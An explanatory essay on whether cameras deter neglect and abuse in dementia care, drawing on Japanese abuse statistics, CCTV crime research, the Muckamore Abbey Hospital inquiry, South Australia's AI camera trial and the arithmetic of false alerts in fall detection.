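# Do cameras deter neglect in dementia care, and what does the evidence imply for monitoring care robots' conversations?

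## What cameras could do about neglect, and why it is hard to measure

Dementia is a decline in memory, language and judgement severe enough to interfere with daily life. Several brain diseases cause it, most often Alzheimer's disease. Many people with dementia come to depend on others for eating, washing and getting to the toilet, often in nursing homes or on hospital wards. Neglect is a failure to give a person care they need, whether or not anyone intends it, such as leaving a drink out of reach, not answering a call, or going a whole night without turning a resident who cannot turn over. Abuse is an act that harms, such as a slap, an insult or a theft. Families, care companies and governments have put cameras in homes, wards and bedrooms to try to prevent both. Care robots now talk with residents to provide company, prompts or reassurance, and may store what both sides said. Anyone who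 wants to use those conversation logs to protect residents must rely mostly on experience with cameras.

### Who reports harm

The case for cameras starts from the difficulty people with dementia have in reporting neglect. A woman with dementia may forget by lunchtime that nobody came in the morning, or remember the pain but lack the words to describe it. Even if she can remember and describe what happened, she depends on the people she would be complaining about for intimate care every day, and she may well be afraid of them. If she also says that her dead husband visited yesterday, people can easily attribute her complaint to the illness.

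Japan has unusually detailed figures on who reports abuse in care. Every year the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (厚生労働省) surveys all 1,741 municipalities, which receive and investigate reports of abuse; Japanese law counts neglect as a type of abuse. *Results of the Fiscal 2024 Survey under the Elder Abuse Prevention Act* (2025) lists 3,633 reports about care staff and 1,220 confirmed cases for the year ending in March 2025. The full survey report on DCnet, the website of Japan's dementia care research centres, gives details of the 4,079 people who made these reports. Only 102 of them (2.5%, up from 1.9% the year before) were older people reporting for themselves. Current staff, former staff and managers made up 54.2%, and relatives 14.6%. At least three quarters of the 2,248 identified victims had dementia that affected their daily lives, and the share is 90.9% if one excludes those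 whose status the municipalities did not know.

Municipalities confirmed abuse in 9.1% of the residents' own reports they looked into, against 14.1% for reports from relatives, 40.5% for current staff and 61.7% for managers. Managers presumably report after finding out a good deal already, and some residents' complaints will be mistaken, so the low rate is not enough to show that officials disbelieved residents. Officials also began checking 44.3% of residents' own reports within two days, slightly more than the 40.1% for staff reports. They reached no decision in 729 cases, and in 110 of these they gave the lack of objective evidence as a reason. In another 28 entries, they said they could not establish the facts with the resident.

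### Four things a camera might do

A recording might have settled some of those cases. But advocates of cameras tend to conflate four functions, and providing evidence is only one of them.

A camera may deter a worker from handling a resident roughly or skipping the two o'clock round, because she expects someone to find out and hold her to account. It may raise a live alarm after a fall, so that someone comes while the resident is still on the floor. This requires a person or program to be watching at the time, and it brings false alerts, which were a problem in South Australia's trial of AI cameras in residents' rooms. A camera may also provide evidence afterwards to a municipality, a court or a family. Finally, it may show staff or managers how care went so that they can change something, possibly without accusing anyone.

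A camera can have some of these effects without the others. A hidden camera can supply evidence, but it won't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. People may be deterred for a while by a dummy camera, which records nothing. A live feed that nobody stores may bring help but leave investigators no footage. Feedback probably works best when staff trust that the footage won't be used to discipline them, which is difficult if the camera is also meant to deter them through fear. Footage is also useful as evidence only if it is kept long enough. In Japan, the median time from a report to the confirmation of abuse by care staff was 43.5 days, so a home that deletes its footage after a month would often have none left by then unless someone had saved it.

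### Deterrence as a chain

Deterrence is the most attractive of the four, because it promises that the harm never happens. It is also the most fragile. Criminologists explain the effect of closed-circuit television (CCTV) on crime by a rational choice: as Gaffney, Jolliffe and White (2023), in *CCTV Toolkit technical report*, describe it, an offender weighs the rewards of an offence against its risks, and the camera raises the risks. For a care worker that risk depends on a sequence. The worker knows of the camera, the camera records the act, someone reviews the recording, and someone acts on what it shows. If each step has a probability, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that the whole chain holds is their product:

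P(chain holds) = P(worker knows) × P(camera records) × P(someone reviews) × P(someone acts)

The numbers below are invented, apart from the 0.16, which comes from the Japanese data.

| Situation | Worker knows | Camera records | Someone reviews | Someone acts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every link strong | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Footage rarely watched | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.015 |
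| Rarely watched, but no blind spots | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.016 |
| Cameras only in corridors and lounges | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.12 |

If one link is weak, the product is roughly as small as that link, and money spent on the other links is almost wasted. Removing every blind spot, for example, raises the product in the second row only from 0.015 to 0.016. The figure of 0.02 for review is not unfairly low. A home with forty bedroom cameras produces 960 hours of footage a day, and an employee who spent an entire eight-hour shift watching one room at a time at normal speed would get through less than 1% of it.

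The 0.16 reflects where harm happens. Of 222 Japanese cases that officials described in enough detail to classify, 65.8% took place in the resident's own room, 13.1% in dining and living rooms, and 2.7% in corridors. The ministry's contractors offer these figures for reference only, because the cases described more fully may be unusual. Still, the figures suggest that cameras in shared spaces, which are the least intrusive, would miss most of the harm people install them to catch.

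Multiplying the probabilities simplifies how deterrence works, because workers respond to the risk they imagine rather than calculating it. A new camera may therefore deter more neglect than the actual risk would justify until staff work out that nobody watches the footage, and a single dismissal might restore the effect for a time. In the long run, though, staff seem unlikely to keep fearing a review that never happens.

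### What the research on crime found

The largest body of evidence on these links comes from city centres, car parks and housing estates. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) pooled 76 evaluations from forty years of research, each of which compared crime before and after the cameras were installed, in an area with cameras and an area without. It reports effects as a ratio, where 1 means that cameras made no difference and higher numbers mean that the areas with cameras did better. For all crime the ratio was 1.14 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.22), which the College of Policing, the professional body for the police in England and Wales, translates as 13% less crime. The largest effects were in car parks. For violent crime, the category in the review closest to physical abuse, 29 evaluations gave a ratio of 1.05 (0.95 to 1.16), which is not a significant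 effect, though a small one remains possible.

The ratio was higher where someone watched the pictures live, at 1.17 (1.08 to 1.27), than where the system only recorded, at 1.02 (0.95 to 1.08). The second result is what one would expect if there was almost no chance of anyone reviewing the recordings.

The contrast suggests only weakly that live monitoring helps, because nobody randomly assigned schemes to it. At least 30 of the 54 monitored schemes were British, and Piza and colleagues found no British evaluation of a system that only recorded. British schemes did better in general, with a ratio of 1.26, so some of the apparent benefit of live monitoring may come from other things they had in common. Schemes that combined cameras with several other measures, such as better lighting or guards, also did better, with a ratio of 1.51. The ratio for cameras alone was 1.08, just short of statistical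 significance. Gaffney and colleagues rated the review "low" on a standard quality checklist and noted that it did not assess bias in the individual studies.

Live monitoring also combines deterrence with a way to call for help. In Security World Market's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought*, Piza attributed the value of live monitoring partly to the chance to send police to an incident as it unfolds. If officers arrive and stop a fight, the crime figures may improve even though the camera deterred nobody. Monitoring achieves little when staff can't get help quickly. Gaffney and colleagues recount an earlier evaluation of 13 English schemes in which control-room staff often had no direct line to the police. When these staff saw a crime, they could only dial the emergency number, where their calls got no priority.

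It is uncertain how far this carries over to a nursing home, where the effect could be stronger or weaker. A care worker is on a rota and the manager can recognise them on screen, which should make the last link stronger than it is for a stranger in a car park. But a care worker can also move out of view more easily. The Conversation's *Why CCTV in care homes could cause more harm than good* points out that there are always corners where nobody is watching. The College of Policing found little sign of this problem in the crime research, where only six of 50 studies that could have detected it reported that crime moved to neighbouring areas. Avoiding cameras may be easier for a carer, who may only have to wait until bath time to be out of view, than for a thief, who has to find another street. The 76 evaluations also counted crimes that people committed, and no adjustment can make those counts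 measure neglect, which is largely care that people fail to give.

### Neglect as an omission

Most people would recognise a slap on screen, but a missed drink is harder to spot because it doesn't happen at any particular moment. Eight hours of footage of a woman lying quietly in bed may show a good night's sleep or serious neglect, depending on whether her care plan required staff to turn her every few hours. A reviewer therefore needs the plan and has to check the whole night, since a clip doesn't show what happened before or after it. The plan also has to be adequate, because staff can follow an inadequate one and still neglect the resident. *State Quality of Care Laws and Nursing Home Outcomes* (Lin, 2019) cites 2013 findings from US federal inspectors, who judged that in 37% of nursing-home stays the facility had either not developed an adequate care plan or not met it.

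Some neglect involves a visible act. Of the 577 people whom Japanese municipalities identified as neglected by care staff, 238 had their use of necessary equipment restricted, which limited what they could ask for or do. For example, a camera over the bed could record someone putting a call button out of reach. The next largest group, 205 people, had gone without necessary care and deteriorated. These figures exclude lesser lapses, because the legal definition covers drastic cuts in food, leaving someone unattended for long periods and other grave failures of a professional duty, according to Nara Prefecture's (奈良県) fiscal 2024 abuse figures (2025). In 86 of the undecided cases, officials saw a problem with the care but could not establish that it amounted to abuse.

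Neglect is also more common among the confirmed victims least able to report it. In residential services, 12.2% of confirmed victims with little or no dementia had suffered neglect, compared with 29.1% of those with the most severe dementia. The share who had suffered psychological abuse fell from 37.2% to 18.1%. These figures cover only cases that came to light, so the differences may partly reflect which kinds of harm are easier to detect. A nurse can find weight loss or a pressure sore, but an insult comes to light only if someone who heard it can repeat it.

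Whether cameras can deter neglect also depends on why care is missed. The threat of punishment works by changing what workers choose to do, but a worker alone on a night shift has to leave one resident waiting when two ring at once. A camera does not help her attend to both. If the threat has any effect in such a home, it may be to make her look for another job.

It is hard to tell how much neglect comes from understaffing. In the ministry's March 2026 report to its Social Security Council, municipalities named heavy staff workload as a factor in 40.9% of confirmed cases, residents who needed a lot of help or called often in 53.5%, and poor knowledge of abuse, rights and restraint in 75.9%. But these figures cover every kind of abuse, and physical abuse had about twice as many victims as neglect. Investigators who start with a particular worker may also find fault with the worker more readily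 than with the rota. Where the rota is to blame, feedback looks more useful than deterrence, provided it reaches the manager who draws up the rota. For example, footage of three calls going unanswered at 3 a.m. is a good reason to add a second person to the night shift.

### Why reported cases mislead

The obvious way to judge a camera programme is to count reported cases before and after. Unfortunately the count depends on two things at once:

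recorded cases = actual cases × share that comes to light

Suppose a group of homes has 200 incidents of neglect a year and 5% are discovered, so the homes record 10 cases. Cameras then prevent a quarter of the incidents and raise the share discovered to 20%, so the homes record 30 of the remaining 150. Recorded cases would triple even though neglect had fallen by a quarter.

Recorded cases of abuse can rise because more abuse is detected or reported, even if care has not become worse. Japanese authorities confirmed 54 cases of abuse by care staff in fiscal 2006, when the law took effect, and 1,220 in fiscal 2024, a more than twentyfold rise that worse care alone is unlikely to explain. For abuse by family members, the ministry found that municipalities with more measures against it recorded more cases per head of the older population, but it found no such relation for care staff. In the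 United States, Lin compared state nursing-home laws with complaints to ombudsmen, the officials who take up residents' grievances. Rules requiring homes to notify someone of a problem were mostly associated with more complaints, while rules requiring them only to document it were associated with fewer. Gaffney and colleagues warn that police statistics may also rise because cameras reveal offences or prompt the public to report them. South Korea's case counts since it required cameras in nursing homes are hard to interpret for the same reason.

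Cameras could also reduce the number of reported cases without making residents better off, because relatives who trust the camera might visit less often and a colleague might assume that the footage makes a report unnecessary. A fair test of whether cameras reduce neglect needs a measure that does not depend on them, such as weight loss, pressure sores or how long staff take to answer a call, recorded in the same way in homes with and without cameras.

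## Muckamore Abbey Hospital, where staff thought the cameras were off

A camera can't deter workers who don't know it may be recording them. At Muckamore Abbey Hospital in Northern Ireland, cameras recorded for two years while staff apparently believed they were off. The footage led to a public inquiry chaired by the barrister Tom Kark. He summarised its final report in the Muckamore Abbey Hospital Inquiry's *Chair's Address* (2026) on 18 June 2026, the day the report was published.

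Muckamore was not a dementia unit. Almost all the patients at the centre of the scandal were autistic or had severe learning disabilities, and some had lived there for decades. Staff also used seclusion, shutting a patient alone in a room, which has no close equivalent in most nursing homes. The hospital is still relevant to dementia care because most of these patients could not speak, so they were even less able to report harm than many people with dementia. Families told the inquiry that they were afraid to complain in case staff retaliated against their relatives. The inquiry also counted neglect as a form of abuse. Families described finding patients unwashed, with faeces under their fingernails, and said some had lost a dramatic amount of weight.

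### Two years of unwatched recordings

In *Statement of David Bingham* (2023), Bingham gave the inquiry a review of the hospital's leadership that he and two colleagues had finished in July 2020. According to the review, the idea of using cameras to protect patients and staff came up around August 2012. A business case was approved in 2014, and cameras were installed in 2015 on the Cranfield wards for men and women, in the psychiatric intensive care unit and on the Sixmile wards.

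Bingham's team concluded that the system was recording from July 2015. The Belfast Health and Social Care Trust, the public body that ran the hospital, paid for regular maintenance but had no policy on how to use the cameras. The Trust took about 25 months to finalise one, which the reviewers called "an inexplicably long time", according to the Northern Ireland Department of Health's *Independent review Muckamore published*. In July and August 2017, notices on the Cranfield and Sixmile wards announced that the cameras would start working on 11 September, so anyone who read one in August had good reason to think that nothing was recording yet.

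Bingham's team talked to staff at all levels and found no sign that anyone had known the cameras were running. Managers had a motive to deny knowing, since they would have had to explain why nobody looked at the footage. The retired employee most likely to have known did not respond to a request to meet. But the notices and the way some staff behaved in front of the cameras fit the staff's account.

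Most of the cameras' footage is gone. The system recorded over old footage after 120 days, or probably somewhat longer because the cameras recorded only when something moved. The surviving footage ran from March to August 2017, so the system had erased about twenty months of earlier recordings before anyone looked at them. A company could lose stored chatbot conversations in the same way if they expire before anyone reads them.

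### How the footage came to light

On 12 August 2017 a staff nurse saw an assault on a patient in the intensive care unit and reported it immediately. The nurse in charge should have started the Trust's safeguarding procedure but emailed the deputy charge nurse to ask for a meeting. They met on 17 August, and the deputy, who found the information vague, emailed the staff nurse for details. The charge nurse heard about the assault on 21 August and acted promptly, and the patient's father learned of it that day. He was used to regular calls about his son, and the nine-day delay worried him. Bingham's team attributed the delay to a breach of policy and found no attempt to hide the assault.

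The father met staff on 25 August and then complained to the Trust. His intervention led to the discovery, in late August or early September, of stored footage showing abuse and poor practice on several wards. The news reached the Trust's headquarters at least two weeks later, on 20 September, and executives then told the police.

The alarm came from a nurse who spoke up and a father who persisted, rather than from the cameras. The footage then revealed abuse well beyond the assault they had complained about. They were also lucky that it still existed. Footage had a 120-day retention limit, so the recording from 12 August 2017 could have been lost from about 10 December, long before the Trust's safeguarding investigation finished in November 2018.

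Reviewers for *A Way to Go*, the first independent review of the abuse, watched 20 minutes of footage. The police eventually reviewed 300,000 hours, according to *Closing Submissions on Behalf of Core Participants* (2025), which sets out the case of two family groups, Action for Muckamore and the Society for Parents and Friends of Muckamore Abbey Hospital. One person watching at normal speed for eight hours a day, 220 days a year, would need about 170 years to get through it all.

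The inquiry decided that it could not assess how much abuse each patient had suffered, but the action taken against staff gives some idea of the scale. By July 2020 the Trust had suspended at least 59 employees because of incidents on the footage and put another 47 under supervision. When the inquiry opened, according to the families' submission, there had been 83 suspensions, 7 dismissals and 34 arrests, and 8 people faced charges. Another 7 prosecutions had followed by March 2025. The Police Service of Northern Ireland's *Statement following Muckamore Public Inquiry* states that 124 people had been reported to prosecutors by June 2026 and calls the case the UK's largest adult safeguarding investigation. Prosecutors decide whom to charge after receiving such a report, so those 124 people had not necessarily been charged or convicted. Criminal proceedings were still going on almost nine years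 after the assault.

### What the footage could prove

Before 2017, families who asked about a bruise or a broken bone were often told that the patient had fallen, self-harmed or got into a fight with another patient. Kark acknowledged that some of these explanations were true. But investigations of complaints were often inconclusive for lack of evidence, partly because so many patients could not give their own account.

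An earlier case at the hospital suggests that abuse was hard to prove with witnesses but no footage. In November 2012, nearly three years before the cameras started recording, employees of a private care provider complained that staff on Ennis ward were abusing patients physically and verbally. The Trust and the police investigated for eleven months. Two members of staff faced assault charges, but one was not convicted and the other won on appeal. The Ennis investigation was much smaller and covered a single ward, so the difference between the 2 people charged there and the 124 reported later does not measure the value of footage.

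The later footage showed staff dragging, pushing and inappropriately restraining patients, according to Patient Safety Learning (2026), a charity that summarised the final report. The footage also showed neglect. The families' submission describes staff on camera ignoring patients while chatting or looking at their phones, and refusing help that patients clearly needed. When a patient is obviously in distress and the worker beside them is looking at a phone, a reviewer can recognise neglect without seeing the care plan.

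Understaffing explains part of what went wrong. The Muckamore Abbey Hospital Inquiry found that chronic staff shortages, particularly from 2012, kept staff from delivering some essential care. But the Trust's chief executive, Cathy Jack, told the inquiry that some of the incidents she saw in the footage involved deliberate force or taunting meant to provoke patients, and that some happened when the ward appeared to have enough staff. Fear of being caught might have changed that kind of conduct.

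The inquiry also treated the footage as confirmation that families had been right to worry about injuries over many years. This goes a little beyond what the recordings can prove, because six months of footage from 2017 cannot show how a patient got a black eye in 2010. But the footage does make it much harder to accept "he did it himself" as the default explanation for such injuries.

### Why ordinary oversight missed it

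Northern Ireland's care regulator, the Regulation and Quality Improvement Authority (RQIA), inspected the hospital more than 100 times between 2009 and 2019. Inspectors often found too few staff and too much use of restraint and other restrictive practices, but they never spotted the abuse. Patient Safety Learning reports that they relied heavily on paperwork and had little contact with patients and families. Inspectors also admitted that staff behaved differently when an inspector arrived on a ward. The regulator had the legal power to review the CCTV footage but did not do so, even after the Trust and the police had watched some of it and raised serious concerns.

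Incident reports did contain a warning. Recorded violence on the wards rose significantly from 2011, and the inquiry found that people at the time attributed this to better reporting. That was possible, but nobody combined the available data to check. They could have looked at whether injuries that needed hospital treatment were rising too, since a better reporting form should have much less effect on those.

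The Trust similarly didn't know how many complaints there were, because wards dealt with many of them locally. The Waterford News & Star's *Muckamore abuse inquiry finds 'profound and deeply troubling' failures in care* reports that the Trust also treated each complaint in isolation and so missed the wider patterns. Its board saw figures that combined Muckamore with the Trust's other services, which hid how bad things were at Muckamore.

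Whistleblowing was no more reliable. Shelley Crawford, an occupational therapist, reported a colleague for kicking and swearing at a patient. She was told that occupational therapists "didn't understand the 'banter'" at Muckamore. Vibe 107.6's *Vulnerable adults left zombified and suffered systematic abuse that went unchecked* reports that the inquiry found a closed staff culture that discouraged people from speaking out. Even the nurse who did everything right on 12 August waited nine days for a proper response.

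### After the discovery

The Trust handled the footage badly. Its safeguarding officers had to watch hours of abuse without sensible procedures or enough support from managers, and many of the hospital's staff reviled them for it. Kark said that the officers felt isolated and vulnerable. The Trust also had to suspend so many people that it filled the gaps mostly with agency workers who had no specific training in learning disability, so patients were still at risk of poor care and even abuse. A home that starts reviewing its footage therefore needs a plan for replacing the staff it may have to suspend, or its residents could be worse off for a while.

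The inquiry made 106 recommendations. It recommended that every facility consider CCTV and consult families. Facilities should also consider cameras in private areas, but use them only where this is in the patient's best interests. People outside the setting should oversee and analyse the footage. Hospitals for people with learning disabilities "should consider the installation of CCTV in the public ...", according to the wording Savage quotes in *Stormont health minister vows 'laser focus' after Muckamore abuse report*.

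The outside reviewers are probably the most useful part of this recommendation, because they would make it less likely that footage goes unwatched or that colleagues protect each other. But Kark does not say in the address how much footage they should watch, or how often. "Should consider" is also a weak instruction, and cameras in public areas would miss what happens in bedrooms, where most of the abuse in the Japanese figures took place. The inquiry also recommends a simpler criminal offence for organisations whose employees deliberately harm patients, with a defence for those that took all reasonable and practical steps to prevent it. This could matter as much as the recommendations on cameras, and an organisation that never looked at its own footage might struggle to use that defence.

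The health minister, Mike Nesbitt, apologised unconditionally on the day of publication. The report gives his department six months, until mid-December 2026, to say which recommendations it accepts, and Nesbitt promised to respond sooner. He was noncommittal about CCTV, calling it a difficult issue to work through alongside the Adult Protection Bill, which had been on hold until the report came out. The PSNI accepted the one recommendation addressed to it and promised to improve how it reviews live investigations.

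### Would known cameras have deterred the abuse?

Before September 2017, staff at Muckamore thought the cameras were off, so the events of that period don't show that cameras fail to deter abuse, or that they would have deterred it if staff had known the cameras were on. The events do show that an organisation can pay to maintain a recording system for two years without anyone looking at the recordings.

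Staff changed their behaviour when inspectors walked in, so at least some of them could behave better when they thought it mattered. This suggests that cameras they knew were recording might also have changed their behaviour. But inspectors visit briefly and are obviously paying attention, while a camera is always there and staff may soon stop noticing it.

After 2017, staff knew that the cameras worked and that colleagues had lost their jobs because of them. Yet according to the families' submission, later footage also captured abuse. The submission quotes a woman whose brother was left alone in a sensory room for two hours in February 2022. He tied a cord around his arm until it bruised and bled, and he banged his head repeatedly. She said that on the CCTV, staff seemed to be talking in another room and looked in only a couple of times, for about a minute each. Serious neglect therefore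 still happened when staff knew about the cameras and after the footage had led to a huge police investigation. We can't tell from one incident whether neglect had become rarer.

Cameras would also probably capture less evidence than these did if staff knew they were recording. The footage was so damning partly because staff saw no reason to hide. If they had known, some might have treated patients better and others might have moved out of view, and either would have left less abuse on film.

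Muckamore might still help show whether cameras deter neglect if the police and the Trust have kept enough footage from after September 2017. Researchers could take random hours from before and after staff found out the cameras were recording, hide the dates from the people scoring them, and compare how often staff ignored patients who needed help. But the suspensions and the agency workers changed who was on the wards, so it would be hard to tell how much of any improvement was due to the cameras.

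## South Australia's trial of AI cameras in residents' rooms

Nobody was watching the cameras at Muckamore. One possible remedy is software that monitors footage continuously and alerts staff when something goes wrong. South Australia tried this in two state-run homes from March 2021 to March 2022. The software raised more than 12,000 alerts that nobody verified as real events, and it missed most of the real ones. Its makers had programmed it to detect falls, calls for help and screams, so the results are only indirect evidence about neglect.

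### Why the state ran the trial

InDaily's *Thousands of false alerts in ‘botched’ aged care CCTV trial* traces the trial to a 2015 case in Adelaide, where a woman's hidden camera caught a carer abusing her parent in a nursing home. SEN News' *Vivotek Rejects False Alarms Claims* reports that the state opposition attributed the trial to the mistreatment of residents at Oakden, a mental health facility for older people. In both accounts, the trial responded to demand for protection from staff.

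Frank Pangallo, a member of the state's upper house, was the leading supporter of cameras. He said in the Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV* (2019) that his party had introduced the health minister to Care Protect, a British company that independently monitors care homes, and that the state had hired it. But the system installed in the homes came from a South Australian technology company. SA Health, the state health department, said the trial's purpose was to find out whether audio-visual monitoring in residential care was acceptable and viable.

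### How an alert reached staff

The two sites are Northgate House, a specialist mental health service for older people, and the residential aged-care service at Mount Pleasant District Hospital. Dementia Australia's *Review into technology and closed-circuit television in aged care* (2022) reports that about two-thirds of aged-care residents have moderate to severe cognitive impairment, so many of the people on camera probably had dementia.

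The company installed cameras and microphones in common areas and bedrooms. Bedroom devices ran only with consent from residents or their guardians, and 41 of the 57 consented, according to InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts*. SEN News reported at the launch that residents could opt in or out at any time.

Ron Alalouff, writing for the security trade site IFSEC Global, reports that when the software detected one of its programmed movements or sounds, it texted a monitoring centre away from the home. An operator there phoned the staff on site, and somebody went to look. The operators never saw any footage, so they couldn't tell a fallen resident from a nurse picking up a slipper, and they passed every alert on to the home. The system saved footage from 90 seconds before each event to five minutes after it. It kept this footage for 60 days and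 then moved it to separate storage for seven years.

The system had four triggers: falls, screams, calls for help and "assist". InDaily reports that "assist" was simply a new label for the "violence" trigger, after staff complained that the old one implied they were abusing residents. This was the closest the system had to a trigger for abuse. A resident who lay quietly in a wet bed all night would not have set off any of the four. If a resident called for help and nobody came, however, the software could in principle have detected the call, and a record of how long staff took to arrive would have measured a kind of neglect.

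### Kneeling nurses

SA Health and the homes had expected up to 10 false alerts a day, according to iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms*. The two sites together got about 33 a day. The consultancy PwC, which evaluated the trial for SA Health, found that a high percentage of the false alerts came from staff bending to one knee, which carers do constantly when they help someone in a chair or on a bed.

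In October 2021 the company added a "sit fall" alert to recognise people who crouch or slide down rather than topple over. The software had trouble distinguishing these movements from dropping to one knee, so false alerts surged further. The company also turned down the microphones because the homes were noisy, added cameras to cover blind spots, and patched the software after it mistook objects such as a coat over a chair for people. Alerts were more common among residents who moved around a lot or often called out loudly, and in cluttered rooms.

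The software got better at detecting real events but still missed most of them. It detected less than 2% between July and December 2021 and 22% between January and March 2022, the best three months of the trial.

Both figures are uncertain. Some of the unverified alerts may have been correct, especially in the last months, when staff no longer responded to every alert. The 22% detection rate depends on an accurate count of events. A later study of people with parkinsonian disorders found that homes miss many falls, so the true rate may have been even lower.

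### The arithmetic of rare events

It would be easy to blame all this on bad software. But a much better detector would also raise mostly false alerts if the events it looked for were rare enough. Three measures help to explain why, and *Exploring the Feasibility of Fall Detection Using Bluetooth Low Energy Channel Sounding* gives the standard formulas:

sensitivity = harmful events that raise an alert ÷ all harmful events

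specificity = harmless events that raise no alert ÷ all harmless events

share of alerts that are true = true alerts ÷ all alerts

Engineers call the last of these precision, and doctors call it positive predictive value. It is the one that staff experience, because they see only the alerts.

Suppose the software has to judge 6,000 events in a home, 6 of them harmful, and it correctly judges 95% of the harmful events and 95% of the harmless ones. On average, it catches 5.7 of the 6 harmful events and raises false alerts for about 300 of the 5,994 harmless ones. A nurse who answers every alert finds a real problem about once in every 54 trips.

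| Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 5.7 | 300 | 1.9% |
| 100% | 95% | 6.0 | 300 | 2.0% |
| 95% | 99% | 5.7 | 60 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 5.7 | 6 | 49% |

Perfect sensitivity would barely increase the share of alerts that are real, because there are only 6 harmful events to find. Nearly all the improvement comes from specificity, which must reach about 99.9% before half the alerts are real.

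A high specificity can also mean very little unless one knows what counts as an event. If each minute in each of the 41 bedrooms with consent counts as one judgement, the software makes 59,040 judgements a day. Even if all 33 daily false alerts had come from those bedrooms, it would have been wrong about only 0.06% of the harmless minutes. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise the system that overwhelmed these two homes as having a specificity of more than 99.9%. The number of false alerts per resident per day would be a much more useful measure.

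Laboratory tests are too small to establish how often these systems give false alerts. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a 2026 review, lists a prototype that made no mistakes on 35 simulated falls and 70 harmless actions by seven participants. With only 70 harmless actions tested, the true false-alert rate could be as high as about 4%. At that rate, the home in the example would get around 250 false alerts.

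### Alert fatigue

When alarms are nearly always false, people start to answer them more slowly or not at all. This alert fatigue is fairly reasonable given the odds in the table. In the last months of the trial, staff could no longer respond to every alert, and at least one alert they left unanswered was for a real fall.

Crikey (2022) reports that staff paused the alerts 18 times because there were too many. Staff also told the evaluators that false alerts took time from residents' care and from giving out medicines. At three minutes each, checking 33 false alerts a day would take more than an hour and a half. Preparation also seems to have been poor. Only a third of staff said they felt a bit or very ready when the trial began, and some who joined later did not know it was running.

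Designers often put sensitivity first, and the Bluetooth study does so explicitly, on the ground that missing a fall is worse than an occasional false alarm. That is right for one alarm considered alone. Over a year, though, the false alarms change how people treat the true ones:

chance that help comes because of the system = chance of an alert × chance that staff respond to it

A more sensitive setting detects more events but can reduce the share of alerts that staff respond to by a larger proportion. The system detected 22% of events, so it could have brought help in at most 22% of cases, even if staff had responded to every alert.

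Residents minded the cameras less than staff did. According to iTnews, residents were generally unconcerned about the false alerts, and some found the extra attention comforting. Surveys of staff and families found no major concern about privacy or the security of the footage. But *12,000 false alerts in failed CCTV aged care trial* (2022), from the state's nursing union, the ANMF (SA Branch), says that staff widely reported discomfort, more about residents' dignity than about being monitored themselves.

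### An inconclusive result

PwC found no evidence that the system had improved or worsened the quality or safety of care. Seventy per cent of staff said it had not improved their ability to respond to safety events.

The trial is weak evidence about cameras in general. It covered only two homes, and the first four months were used for calibration. For six of the remaining months, the software missed almost all the events it was meant to detect, so any benefit from faster help would have been too small to find. PwC did not assess what the technology could do, and it thought the organisers might have underestimated how long the system would take to adapt to a care home. It advised more testing in realistic conditions before anyone installed cameras throughout a home. There had been doubts from the start about whether the movements the software was programmed to recognise matched how residents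 moved.

The trial tested deterrence even less. Staff had little reason to expect anyone to review an ordinary shift, since the operators saw no footage and the system was designed to detect falls and noises. National Seniors Australia's *Aged care CCTV trial ‘failures’ reported* reports the evaluation's point that monitoring safety and quality requires different camera systems and strategies from detecting abuse. It is a pity that this distinction did not shape the trial from the beginning, given the scandals that led to the trial.

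The trial's final cost was A$839,564, against a budget of A$785,000, according to the government's answer to Pangallo in the Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial*. That is nearly A$15,000 per resident, though some of it paid for development that a second trial would not need. The equipment was left on the walls but switched off.

### Whether newer systems do better

The most encouraging field result comes from north-west England, where the health service put about 800 ceiling lamps with built-in cameras and fall-detection software into care homes, mostly in the bedrooms of residents at high risk of falling. *Evaluation of Nobi Pilot, Lancashire and South Cumbria*, by Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues, compared a period when the lamps only recorded falls with a period when they also alerted staff. Average staff response time dropped from 11 minutes to just under 3, and falls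 dropped from 1.85 to 1.28 per resident per month. Ambulance call-outs fell by 23% compared with homes that had no lamps.

The ambulance figure is the most convincing because it comes from the ambulance service and has a comparison group. The figures for falls come from the lamps and compare the same homes before and after, so other changes in the homes could explain part of the drop. Response times matter more for neglect than falls, since a resident left on the floor for an hour has gone without care, whatever caused the fall.

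Lancashire and South Cumbria had already had problems similar to South Australia's. In July 2023 the region installed cheap radar sensors, and the homes reported false alerts and alarm fatigue. The lamps, by contrast, check before raising an alarm. Lancaster University's *Lancashire and South Cumbria Care home falls cut by a third* explains that after a fall the lamp asks aloud whether the resident is all right. If the resident calls for help or doesn't reply, the lamp sends staff a message with an image so they can see what has happened.

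Suppose a second check like this in the earlier example is also right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's. The 300 false alerts would fall to 15 while more than 5 true ones would remain, so about a quarter of the remaining alerts would be real. The operators in South Australia could have made such a check if they had been able to see a picture, though residents would have lost some privacy.

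Besides raising alarms, the lamps came on softly when a resident got out of bed, and staff used the playback as feedback, to see why people had fallen and then move furniture. This may be why falls dropped, since an alarm that sounds after a fall can't prevent that fall. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a 2025 systematic review, found that the evidence did not confirm that detection systems reduce falls or injuries from them. Only one of the nine studies that counted falls found a significant benefit.

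Other recent results look more like South Australia's. In *Implementation and Evaluation of Privacy-Preserving Computer Vision-Based Fall Detection Technology* (2026), Franciosi and Magtibay surveyed staff at a 102-bed care home and a 50-suite assisted living facility. The fall-detection system turned people into stick figures to protect privacy. It repeatedly mistook residents in reclined wheelchairs for people who had fallen, and staff made extra checks by hand.

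*Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* (2026) reports figures that most studies leave out. Among people with parkinsonian disorders, which make falls common, the software detected 39 of 74 falls, while the facility's usual reporting picked up only 21. Of the software's alerts, 45.3% were true, so there were about 47 false alerts in 267 days of observation. If each of those days covers one resident, the same rate among 57 residents would produce about 10 false alerts a day, the most that the South Australian homes had thought they could tolerate.

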